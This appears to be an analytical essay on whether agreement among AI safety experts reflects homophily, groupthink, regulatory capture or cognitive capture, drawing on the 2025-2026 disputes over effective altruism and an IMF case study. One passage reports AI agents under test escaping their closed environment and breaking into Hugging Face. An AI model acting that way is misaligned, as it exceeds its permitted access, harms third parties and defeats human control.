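# How to tell a close-knit expert field from groupthink or capture, tested on AI safety

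## The accusation against AI safety and the organisations it names

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through human misuse or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. Some of it is technical, such as tests for dangerous abilities or methods for keeping a model under human control, and some is advocacy for laws and standards. Many people who do this work believe that a capable enough system could escape human control and, in the worst case, wipe out humanity.

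Experts in a young field tend to know each other. When they share employers, donors and friends, outsiders have trouble telling why they agree. The experts may have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, talked each other out of their doubts, or slowly come to think like whoever pays them. Since October 2025, officials in the Trump administration, and later a good part of the American press, have given the least charitable of these explanations for agreement in AI safety.

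### A small field and its funders

In an October 2026 backgrounder, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard traced much of the worry about AI to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and to the online community of "rationalists" that grew up around him. Effective altruism (EA), a related movement whose adherents try to do the most good per dollar or hour, supplied much of AI safety's early money and many of its people. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to launch GiveWell, which compares charities by their results. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income.

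*I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* is a hostile account from September 2026 by the blogger DataRepublican. It says that effective altruism (EA), a movement about cheap ways of saving lives, ended up in AI because of the argument that, if future lives count, extinction is so large a loss that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. People in EA do make this argument, though many don't need it because they think the chance is not tiny. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes people who went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they expected AI to advance humanity but thought it might well destroy humanity without better methods of control. She also cites a 2024 survey in which the movement's members were 70% left-leaning, 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average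 age of 32.4.

So the overlap has a dull explanation available from the start. A graduate who decided ten years ago that this was the most pressing problem in the world had few places to apply, few donors to ask and the same conferences to attend as everyone else who had decided it. Effective altruists "are not numerous", according to an Economist leader that ran as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, and yet they helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic, in the belief that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. (The leader adds that by creating more labs they probably sped it up.)

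A few organisations come up repeatedly in the dispute. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder with a stake in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a critique from the left, names Moskovitz and Tallinn as the rich backers who stayed in the movement after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The collapse ruined FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the movement's most famous donor and an early investor in Anthropic.

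Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 as a guard against dangerous AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by a group that included the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. METR is a nonprofit that tests what the most capable models can do. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies how to keep such models from subverting the people in charge of them.

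The personal ties are real, and some are very close. Karnofsky, who moved from GiveWell to help run Open Philanthropy, was once Dario Amodei's roommate. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Dario Amodei says he is not part of EA.

### From "regulatory capture" to "Doomer Industrial Complex"

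The accusation began as a claim about one company's commercial motives. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI and crypto czar, replied to a post on X in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Regulatory capture means an industry bending rules to its own advantage. On Sacks's theory, a rich lab frightens lawmakers into passing rules that it can afford to follow and start-ups can't. Vice President JD Vance had already suggested more generally that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer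 moment* recalled.

Within days, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had widened the target to an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). By November Sacks was blaming the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a billion-dollar plot by a shadow network of effective altruists (Roytburg, 2025). In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* carried an intermediate version of the accusation, which was that effective altruists had hired about six lobbyists and lobbying firms with Republican ties as "cover".

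In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand employees of AI labs signed a letter calling for slower AI development. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X claiming that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking governments and labs to limit the speed of development. His rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it.

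According to DataRepublican, right-wing commentators on X asked almost at once whether Coxon's thread was part of a campaign. One of them, Kevin Bass, traced funding to nonprofits such as METR. Others traced it further, and they kept coming back to the label "effective altruism". The press took this up within a week, when *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) relayed critics' talk of a coordinated campaign. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) cites an Axios report of a memo circulating in the White House that called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. The New York Post used the phrase "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller used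 "AI Doomsday Cartel".

The accusation in 2025 was that a company was stoking fear to shut out competitors, and by 2026 it was that AI safety is a doomsday cult. These are hard to reconcile, because a company using fear this way needn't believe its own warnings, whereas a doomsday cult believes them by definition. DataRepublican accepts that effective altruists are sincere and holds it against them, arguing that they *want* their own people in charge of both AI development and AI safety. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* makes both accusations, describing an "AI cartel" that would freeze out smaller firms through compliance costs and outside evaluators who "just happen to be" like-minded friends from San Francisco. People can believe something and also profit from it, but proof that Amodei means what he says would badly damage Sacks's original theory and leave the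 cult theory untouched, so anyone testing "the accusation" has to say which one they mean.

The suspicion also comes from the left. *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published by the left-leaning Talking Points Memo, finds it uncanny that one milieu is everywhere among both the people building AI and those sounding the alarm. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, makes the opposite criticism of the same people. In Shapira's interview with her, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she called one well-known safety thinker a "sellout" for joining Anthropic.

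### The replies, and the accusers' own money

Anthropic answered Sacks within a week. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had backed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic says it supported this exemption and proposed an early form of it. Amodei added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". The exemption is the better argument, since anyone can check it in the text of the law and it would be odd to ask for it if the aim were to burden small rivals. The point about customers is weaker, because few of the start-ups that buy Claude would compete with it.

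Others vouched for the company's sincerity. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", while acknowledging that his firm had invested in it. Albergotti (2025), who had no such stake, drew on years of assessing corporate claims in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gave a more useful argument, based on how the labs treat their employees. If the warnings were marketing or a bid for regulatory capture, he argued, the labs would hardly discourage employees from voicing them, and the most worried employees would not keep having to resign in order to speak. The accusation is a poor explanation for such discouragement. But the strength of his argument depends on how firmly the labs discourage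 their staff, which he attributes mostly to cultural pressure, and a company might also prefer that only its chief executive deliver an alarming message.

Leaders of EA organisations mostly replied that critics had misdescribed the movement. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Agence France-Presse, in the piece Khaleej Times carried, that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement (Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*), cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. These replies bear on whether EA is a doomsday cult, but not on whether the part of EA that works on AI has gone wrong.

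In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) instead asked who was paying the accusers. He collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword search, picked out dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, from the "doomer cult" to criticism of METR. All nine spiked straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston traced much of the volume to accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and advocacy groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the loudest critics have no known industry ties.

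Johnston runs an industry watchdog, the Midas Project, and his analysis has the same flaw as the theories it answers. He searched for people repeating certain messages and found them, and many had friends and funders in common. A thread with over 170 million views could draw a burst of hostile posts without anyone organising them.

The follow-up that November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, has stronger evidence. In it, Philip Dowdell followed shortened links in influencers' posts and found that they passed through a tracking address he attributes to Urban Legend, a marketing firm whose terms promise creators a fee per "conversion". He concluded that over 80 influencers had likely taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American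 AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, marketing agencies working for the same group had offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video for messages about the threat of Chinese AI. Payment records and tracking codes point to an organiser, because people who merely happened to agree would not produce them.

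An accuser with an interest may still be right, and the safety side also receives money from anonymous donors. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* (April 2026), Transformer calculated that Public First Action, a group campaigning for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from such donors to political committees.

### The Stanford Review's argument from ties

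The fullest statement of the 2026 accusation is an October investigation in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. The Stanford Review claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It describes the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay as stages of that effort. Most of the article lists facts, but its conclusion is a different kind of claim.

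The facts concern jobs, grants, forum accounts and relationships. Two nonprofits gave the July letter organisational support. Page Hedley, who co-leads one of them, Guidelight AI Standards, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015. Hedley worked from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The other nonprofit, Encode AI, receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. On 26 August METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on the break-in. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an EA society at Exeter in 2015 and built METR inside an organisation led by Paul Christiano, another former roommate of Dario Amodei. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, is Christiano's wife and used to work at Coefficient Giving, one of Redwood's largest donors. The Review also reports whom Redwood's co-founder used to date.

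Even if every item is accurate, some are weaker evidence than the article suggests. FTX collapsed in 2022, so its money reached Longview well before Hedley arrived there. The article ties Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to Anthropic through a donation he made in April to a political committee called Jobs and Democracy. The committee's parent group is Public First Action, whose main funder is Anthropic. But Transformer reported that same month that Anthropic had earmarked its $20 million so that the group could not use it to influence federal elections, and that the committees' money came from other donors.

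The timings around Coxon are the strongest evidence in the piece. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts, including one belonging to Encode's general counsel, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Readers of the interview could have gone looking for him, but it is more likely that somebody was tipped off. So Coxon planned his exit with a newspaper and perhaps with a few sympathisers, as people who resign in protest often do. The Review infers from this a "premeditated media run" by the EA network, and from that a plan stretching back to July. It offers no message, meeting, instruction or payment connecting one stage to the next. The sequence fits just as well with each event prompting the next, starting when an AI company's agents attacked another firm and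 people who had worried about exactly that for ten years reacted, each at their own speed.

The writers also started from the people who acted and worked backwards to their connections. They didn't count the equally well-connected people who signed nothing, or check whether a similar map of experts in any other small field would look different. Musk doesn't fit the theory well, because in October 2025 he backed Sacks in a spat with Hoffman, who had just defended Anthropic, and eleven months later he endorsed Amodei's essay. Someone could use the same method to implicate nearly anyone. For example, Peter Thiel co-founded The Stanford Review and David Sacks edited it as a student, but neither fact shows that Sacks had anything to do with the article.

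If a network had orchestrated the events of 2026, its members would be connected through funders, former employers, online forums and marriages. People in a field this small and young would have these connections anyway, so finding more of them does little to show whether the accusation is true. Testing each version of the accusation requires identifying findings that would be expected if it were true and surprising if it were false.

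## Four explanations for agreement among experts

Critics of AI safety agree that its experts think too much alike, but they allege different faults. David Sacks accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which strictly means that an industry has acted to turn rules or their enforcement away from the public interest. Holly Elmore's complaint about safety thinkers who join the labs is closer to *cognitive capture*, in which experts or officials sincerely adopt the outlook of the industry or funder they should judge, without being paid or ordered to. People who call the field a doomsday cult are mostly alleging *groupthink*, poor collective judgement that arises when members of a cohesive group suppress doubts to keep agreement. The fourth explanation is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other, by preference or because they meet in the same places. It is nobody's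 fault, and it could produce most of the pattern the critics describe.

The experts may also be right, which is compatible with the other explanations because people can reach a correct conclusion among friends, under pressure or to the benefit of whoever pays them. The four explanations affect how much weight the agreement deserves as evidence and whether anyone has behaved badly. The Stanford Review's "premeditated effort" doesn't fit any of them neatly, because advocacy groups of every kind plan campaigns, and planning alone is neither bad judgement nor self-dealing.

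### Homophily

In the classic 1954 study of homophily, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton examined friendships in two communities and distinguished similarity of status, such as age, race or education, from similarity of values. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed the research up to the end of the century and found homophily in nearly every relationship researchers had measured, from marriage to professional advice to merely appearing together in public.

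People associate with others like them partly because those are the people available. If nine in ten people at a company are engineers, an engineer who picks lunch companions at random will mostly eat with engineers. McPherson and colleagues call this *baseline homophily*, and any similarity beyond it *inbreeding homophily*. Inbreeding homophily, as they define it, includes the effects of personal taste, of clubs and other small settings that sort people further, and of traits that go together. For example, someone who only wants to talk to mathematicians will probably end up with a mostly male circle without preferring men.

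The effects can be large. In one national American survey, only 8% of adults who named at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would have produced. Third-graders in another study formed 88% of their friendships within their own grade, since those are the children whom schools put in the room with them. When researchers compared the effect of such settings with the effect of personal choice, the settings usually mattered more. (Education is a partial exception. Within voluntary groups, people's own choices did more than the make-up of the group to bring the similarly educated together.)

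A list of roommates and spouses, like the one in The Stanford Review, means little without a baseline. Dario Amodei's former roommates should be compared with the people he could plausibly have lived with at the time. If many of those people were young, technical and interested in doing good, it is not very surprising that two of his roommates later became prominent in AI safety. It is more surprising if he had hundreds of other candidates. Either way, knowing who met whom doesn't establish why they agree, which is what the accusation is about.

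In the 1970s Jere Cohen and Denise Kandel used data that followed teenagers over time to study why they resembled their friends, in school achievement or in smoking marijuana. They found that most of the resemblance came from teenagers choosing friends who were already like them. Sociologists had long mistakenly attributed it to the friends' influence. McPherson and colleagues think that most of the resemblance between friends' political opinions almost certainly comes from choosing similar friends too.

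Anyone who infers influence from a snapshot of AI safety's network is repeating the old mistake. The remedy is to look at dates. A researcher who was writing about the dangers of AI before she met her funder didn't get the idea from the funder. Page Hedley of Guidelight, for instance, was on the EA Forum nine years before he joined Longview Philanthropy, which suggests that Longview hired someone who already had the interest. (The forum may still have influenced him.)

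I wouldn't want to lean too hard on teenagers, though.

Adults who work together seem to make each other's judgements more alike. McPherson and colleagues cite a study of nonprofit officers in which members of the same professional organisations developed closer personal ties and more similar assessments of prospective donors. In an American state legislature, members who sat on the same committees became friends and voted alike. Both settings resemble AI safety more than a high school does.

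Two further findings show why homophily is easy to mistake for the suppression of dissent. People tend to assume that their friends share their opinions because they don't discuss the areas where they differ. Members who are unlike the rest of a voluntary group are also more likely to leave it. A field can therefore look more unanimous than it is and keep losing its doubters, even if nobody has silenced or expelled them.

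Agreement that comes from homophily doesn't imply misconduct, but it is still weak evidence. If 500 people entered a field because the same argument convinced them, we learn little from a poll showing that all 500 believe it, except that the argument convinces some people. The opinion of a competent outsider who assessed the argument without being self-selected for believing it is worth more than the opinion of any one of the 500.

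### Dense networks in young fields

Sociologists of science described small, close-knit circles of researchers long before anyone worried about the one in AI safety. Nicholas Mullins studied the "phage group", biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria and who helped to create molecular biology. He based a model of how a specialty grows on this group, and Harvey (2012) sets out the model in detail in *Social Research Glossary*.

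A specialty begins with a few scientists who see a problem in the same new way and may not know each other. They start to talk regularly in twos and threes and to recruit others. If they have some early success, a cluster forms around key figures at one or a few institutions, typically at least three people with doctorates, plus their students. The cluster gets its own name and culture, and its members have fewer contacts outside it. Finally the students get jobs elsewhere, universities set up regular training, and the community spirit fades. Most groups never get that far. To do so, a group needs a programme of research, somewhere to train students, an organiser and money.

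AI safety in the 2010s looks a lot like Mullins's cluster, including its organisers and funding. Mullins and Belver Griffith argued in *Science* in 1972 that such coherent groups appear throughout the sciences, though Harvey objects that Mullins offered only a few unsystematic illustrations to show that his model applies generally.

Better evidence came from counting. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, traced who had written papers with whom in nine fields, among them string theory, quantum computing, prion research and nanotechnology. They found that the number of co-authorship links in a field, E, grows with the number of authors, N, according to

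E = c × N^α

where c and α are constants that differ between fields. If α were exactly 1, links would grow in step with authors and the average author would always have the same number of them. In all nine fields α was above 1, between 1.05 for bird flu and 1.38 for cosmological inflation. At string theory's value of 1.36, doubling the number of authors multiplies the links by about 2.6, so the average author has 28% more of them than before.

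At some point as the network thickens, most of the many small clusters of collaborators join up, so that a chain of shared papers connects nearly any author to nearly any other. This happened when authors had on average between about two and four links each. The number of authors at that point ranged from 18 in bird flu and 114 in inflation to 6,285 in sustainability science. Around that time the network looked like a string of tight cliques, with a few people linking each clique to the next. A journalist could therefore draw an impressive diagram of the links between members of almost any established field.

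Nine fields that all went on to flourish might be a biased sample. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) addressed this by sorting more than 189,000 articles into fields by content and examining the co-authorship network in each. The shift from scattered groups to one dense, dominant network appeared in many fields, and again in a second collection of articles. *Visual Conceptualizations and Models of Science* (2009) summarises earlier work by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur in which networks grew denser after a period of discovery because shared concepts and tools drew people together. On that account, researchers agree before they form close ties.

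The exception in that earlier work was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could happen at room temperature, which other laboratories mostly failed to reproduce. The number of links between authors in that field grew only in proportion to the number of authors. But one failed field is weak evidence that a dense network is a sign of health. String theory is among the fields in the sample whose networks grew denser fastest, and the physicist Lee Smolin accused it of groupthink in a 2006 book. A shared mistake could presumably bring collaborators together as well as a shared discovery can.

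Self-citation looks even more common in very small fields. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* found 110 citation links between papers on how to estimate the number of athletes who dope. In 49 of them, the citing and cited papers shared at least one author. The paper attributes this to a small pool of experts who keep working in the same teams.

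These studies, which count papers, make it hard to criticize AI safety for dense collaboration, but none of them measured how many researchers in a normal young field marry each other or depend on the same two or three donors. Anyone arguing that AI safety's marriages and funding are ordinary or unusual will need those figures for comparable fields.

### Groupthink

The journalist William H. Whyte coined "groupthink" in *Fortune* in 1952 to mean conformity that people openly defend as right and good. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis gave the word its current meaning in the early 1970s. He wanted to know why President Kennedy's able advisers approved the disastrous 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and he found similar failures before Pearl Harbor and during the escalation in Vietnam.

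In Janis's account, members of a close group value their place in it and good relations with the others. A member who has a doubt keeps quiet to avoid spoiling the mood. The others hear no objection and conclude that everyone agrees, which makes the next doubter feel more alone and even less inclined to speak. The group then commits to a plan that several members privately think is bad.

Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient, since a close group with a habit of arguing would be safe. The danger grows if the group also has structural faults: isolation from outsiders, a leader who announces a preference before the discussion, no agreed method for reaching decisions, or members with the same background and ideology. Stress from an outside threat, a recent failure or a moral dilemma also increases the danger.

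Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members have an illusion of invulnerability and take excessive risks, and they don't question the group's morality. They explain away warnings and regard opponents as evil, weak or stupid. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for unanimity, and put pressure on anyone who objects, often by questioning that person's loyalty. Some become self-appointed "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest. Janis said that such a group surveys its options and objectives poorly, ignores the risks of its favourite plan, never reconsiders rejected options, gathers little information and reads it selectively, and makes no backup plan.

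AI safety has many of the risk factors for groupthink. Its members are close, and the effective altruists among them are mostly young, white, male and left-leaning. Members believe they face a catastrophic threat, and the collapse of FTX was a recent and very public failure. But these risk factors don't prove groupthink, and some of its symptoms are so common among committed people that they are weak evidence of it. Most political movements, including the one that talks about an "AI Doomsday Cartel", believe in their own morality and think badly of their opponents. Self-censorship and mindguarding would be much stronger evidence, but they are harder to see from outside.

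Laboratory experiments have given the theory of groupthink limited support. In 1977 the psychologist Matie Flowers had small teams of acquaintances or strangers discuss a problem under leaders she had trained either to invite opinions or to push their own. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew each other made no clear difference. By 1998, when James Esser reviewed the research, there was considerably better evidence that directive leaders damage a discussion than that closeness does. In another review that year, Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink in the quarter-century since Janis's book, and noted that his concepts were hard to measure.

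A defender of Janis can fairly answer that acquaintances in an experiment are unlike a cabinet that has worked together through a crisis, and that he never claimed cohesion was enough to cause groupthink. But since even Janis required more than cohesion, a critic can't conclude that experts have stopped thinking just because they are close.

Janis's case studies have another weakness. He picked famous disasters and looked for symptoms of groupthink when he already knew the outcomes. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in 1993 that the groupthink model rested on unstated and restrictive assumptions, such as that groups meet mainly to make better decisions and that pressure towards consensus is what makes those decisions worse. An adviser may also keep quiet for his own political reasons. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using records that Janis hadn't had, and concluded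 that political calculation explained more of Kennedy's and Johnson's decisions than groupthink did.

Janis was also writing about small groups, of a dozen or so people in a room with a leader and a decision to make. A research field has no single meeting at which to stay silent and no single leader whom everyone wants to please. Its members can publish a disagreement, take a job elsewhere or start a rival organisation. "AI safety suffers from groupthink" is therefore a metaphor, unless somebody can show that people across many organisations are withholding doubts for fear of losing jobs, grants or friends. Such fears could suppress dissent across a field as politeness does in a committee. A field can also go wrong without anyone hiding doubts, as in models where densely connected researchers share early results and settle on the wrong answer too soon.

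The theory fits much better when the accusation is about a particular body, such as a grantmaker's investment committee, a nonprofit's board or the executives deciding whether to release a model. These are all small groups with leaders and decisions to make, so one can ask who raised an objection, what happened next, and whether members said something different in private.

### Regulatory capture

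George Stigler, a Chicago economist, set out the modern theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something industries buy. The state can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. In return, industries can give politicians votes and money. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), a law professor's case against AI-specific statutes, cites Stigler's paper for the conclusion that industries generally obtain the regulation they live under and that it works mainly in their favour.

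The public lets this happen because each person has less incentive to act than the firms do, a difference the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. If a rule costs each household a dollar a year and earns a few firms $100 million, the firms will hire lobbyists and the households won't notice. Dickinson applies this to technology and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

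Stigler tested his idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because heavy trucks took their freight, while farmers who used trucks wanted high ones. If the limits served only to protect roads, they should have depended only on road quality. Road quality did matter, but limits were also higher where more farms had trucks and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucking. Because the test compared many states and took road quality into account, it is much stronger evidence than a list of who benefits from one law.

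A safety law could help Anthropic and still be a good law, so benefit to a company alone doesn't prove capture. Proof has to establish what the public interest required, that the law departed from it, and that the industry helped cause the departure. By the same standard, it would also be regulatory capture if AI companies and their investors used political money to block a safeguard that the public needed. Dickinson's general expectation that big firms will win is a reason to look closely at any AI statute, but it doesn't show whether a particular statute went wrong.

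Regulatory capture is an odd explanation for agreement among experts, because a company can get the rule it wants even when the experts disagree. Where the two are connected, the link is probably what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported the same bans because they sold more when the shops were shut. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has funded opponents of AI regulation, used this comparison against AI safety in 2023. It is a better theory than the claim that everybody is faking, since researchers can be sincere while companies are self-interested. But it doesn't imply that the Baptists reasoned badly, and they may have been right about alcohol.

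### Cognitive capture

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American officials trusted large banks to manage their own risks. Some officials may have hoped for jobs on Wall Street, but that seemed an incomplete explanation, because they apparently believed what they said. In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter described the Federal Reserve as a victim of "cognitive regulatory capture". James Kwak developed the idea in a 2014 essay, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, and proposed that regulators absorb an industry's outlook through identity, status and relationships.

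Officials more readily accept a view from people they regard as their own kind. The same is true of people they admire as cleverer or more successful, particularly on technical subjects that officials can't easily check. They also find it unpleasant to rule against people they see at dinner or expect to meet again. All of this can happen without any material interest. New technologies may make the problem worse. Dickinson cites an argument that existing agencies lack the expertise to regulate them and so have to ask the industry's experts for guidance.

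This could happen in AI safety. An evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims, might employ people who used to work at the lab, consider its researchers the most serious in the world and spend weekends with them. If the lab said that a worrying result was an artefact of the test, these employees might believe it a little too quickly, and they would truthfully report that nobody had pressured them.

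Honest persuasion looks almost the same as this kind of influence. The lab's staff usually do know most about its models, so an evaluator who comes to agree with them may just have learned something. The financial example has the same problem, because many academic economists with no banker friends also thought that markets would discipline banks. Kwak's channels are plausible, and psychologists have good evidence that people defer to their own group and to those with high status, but that evidence does not measure how much this deference changed any particular decision.

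Bias in favour of a particular party would distinguish capture from the other explanations. A captured evaluator would be more lenient towards the lab it is close to than towards rival labs with similar results, or would demand stronger evidence for bad news than for good. An accuser therefore has to name the captor. If Anthropic has captured part of the field, the field should be lenient towards Anthropic, and calls for stricter rules on all frontier labs don't fit that explanation well unless the rules favour Anthropic. If a donor such as Dustin Moskovitz has captured it, grantees should have moved towards his opinions after receiving the money, including on matters where he has nothing to gain financially. His stake in Anthropic would make these two kinds of capture hard to separate in practice.

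Capture of either kind requires a captor who benefits, in money or at least in influence, while groupthink does not. Nobody in Kennedy's circle profited from the Bay of Pigs, which is partly why Janis found it so puzzling. If AI safety's experts have exaggerated the danger and wasted their careers, and no company or donor is better off, that would point to groupthink or a plain mistake. Showing that no one had gained from their warnings would nearly rule out capture, though showing that Anthropic had gained would not be enough to prove it.

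### What each explanation would lead an observer to expect

The four explanations can operate at the same time. Homophily might lead a group of friends to found a nonprofit, whose board might then keep quiet about doubts over a large partnership. The staff might come to share the partner's outlook, and the partner might cite their work when lobbying for a rule that hurts its competitors. Each step would need its own evidence. The table lists what one would expect to see if a single explanation accounted for most of the agreement. These expectations follow from the mechanisms above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

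| Observation | Homophily | Groupthink | Cognitive capture | Regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of views | Narrow on the beliefs that drew people in, wide and open on other matters | Narrower in public than in private, especially after leaders have spoken | Narrow where the patron's interests are at stake, wider elsewhere | No clear expectation; experts may disagree while the industry gets its rule |
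| Funding terms | Funders back people who already agreed with them and set no conditions on findings | No clear expectation; the pressure comes from other members | Long dependence and close contact, usually without explicit conditions | Industry money aimed at a particular rule, official or election |
| Treatment of dissenters | They get a hearing, but many never join or drift away | Colleagues press them to conform and question their loyalty, or they censor themselves | Critics of the patron seem naive or unserious; critics of others do well | Lawmakers give the industry's opponents little access or ignore them |
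| Who gains from decisions | Nobody in particular | Possibly nobody, and the group itself may lose | The patron, repeatedly, even without asking | The industry or its leading firms, at the public's expense |
| Response to disconfirming evidence | People update about as much as outsiders who started with the same beliefs | Members explain it away or keep it from the group | People examine it more harshly when it hurts the patron | The industry's position follows its interests, whatever the evidence |

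## What counts as proof, and how to weigh it

Since the 2008 financial crisis, official investigators have reported groupthink or capture at the International Monetary Fund, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and in British pandemic planning. None of these cases involved AI, but they are useful because the investigators could read internal papers or question staff in confidence, and so look for the behaviour directly instead of inferring it from who knew whom. Parts of their findings are still weaker than they first appear.

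### The IMF before the financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the economies of its member countries, and its job includes warning them of trouble. It gave few clear warnings before the financial crisis, and as late as April 2007 its main message was optimistic. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, an internal watchdog that doesn't answer to management, investigated why and reported its findings in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011).

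The evaluators asked whether the Fund had noticed the risks that were making the financial system fragile. They didn't blame it for failing to predict the crisis or its date. They read internal and public documents, mostly from 2004 to 2007, and interviewed current and former staff, managers, board members and officials from member countries. They also ran focus groups and workshops, and consulted private financial firms and other institutions such as the European Central Bank.

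The evaluators found both groupthink, for which they cited Janis, and "intellectual capture", another name for cognitive capture. They saw groupthink in how staff related to each other. IMF staff were a cohesive group of macroeconomists who didn't question their shared belief that markets would discipline banks and that advanced economies were unlikely to have crises. The intellectual capture was by the governments that staff monitored. American and British officials had better data and large teams of well-qualified economists, and IMF staff were uncomfortable contradicting them and sometimes "in awe" of them.

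The evaluators were less sure about capture. In their detailed discussion they wrote only that this was "perhaps" a case of it, though their summary drops the "perhaps". They also admitted that their ranking of the causes rested on subjective judgement. A later document, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evaluation Framework*, combines groupthink and intellectual capture under the single heading "mindset".

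Interviewees also described a fear of speaking out. Several senior staff thought that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was punished for a conventional assessment that turned out wrong. Many believed that management would side with a powerful government against its own economists. Nobody reported overt pressure from the United States, although some other large countries pressed staff to tone down criticism. An economist who keeps quiet to protect her job still disagrees, so she isn't cognitively captured. Her silence is closer to groupthink, though her motive is more ordinary than that of Janis's advisers.

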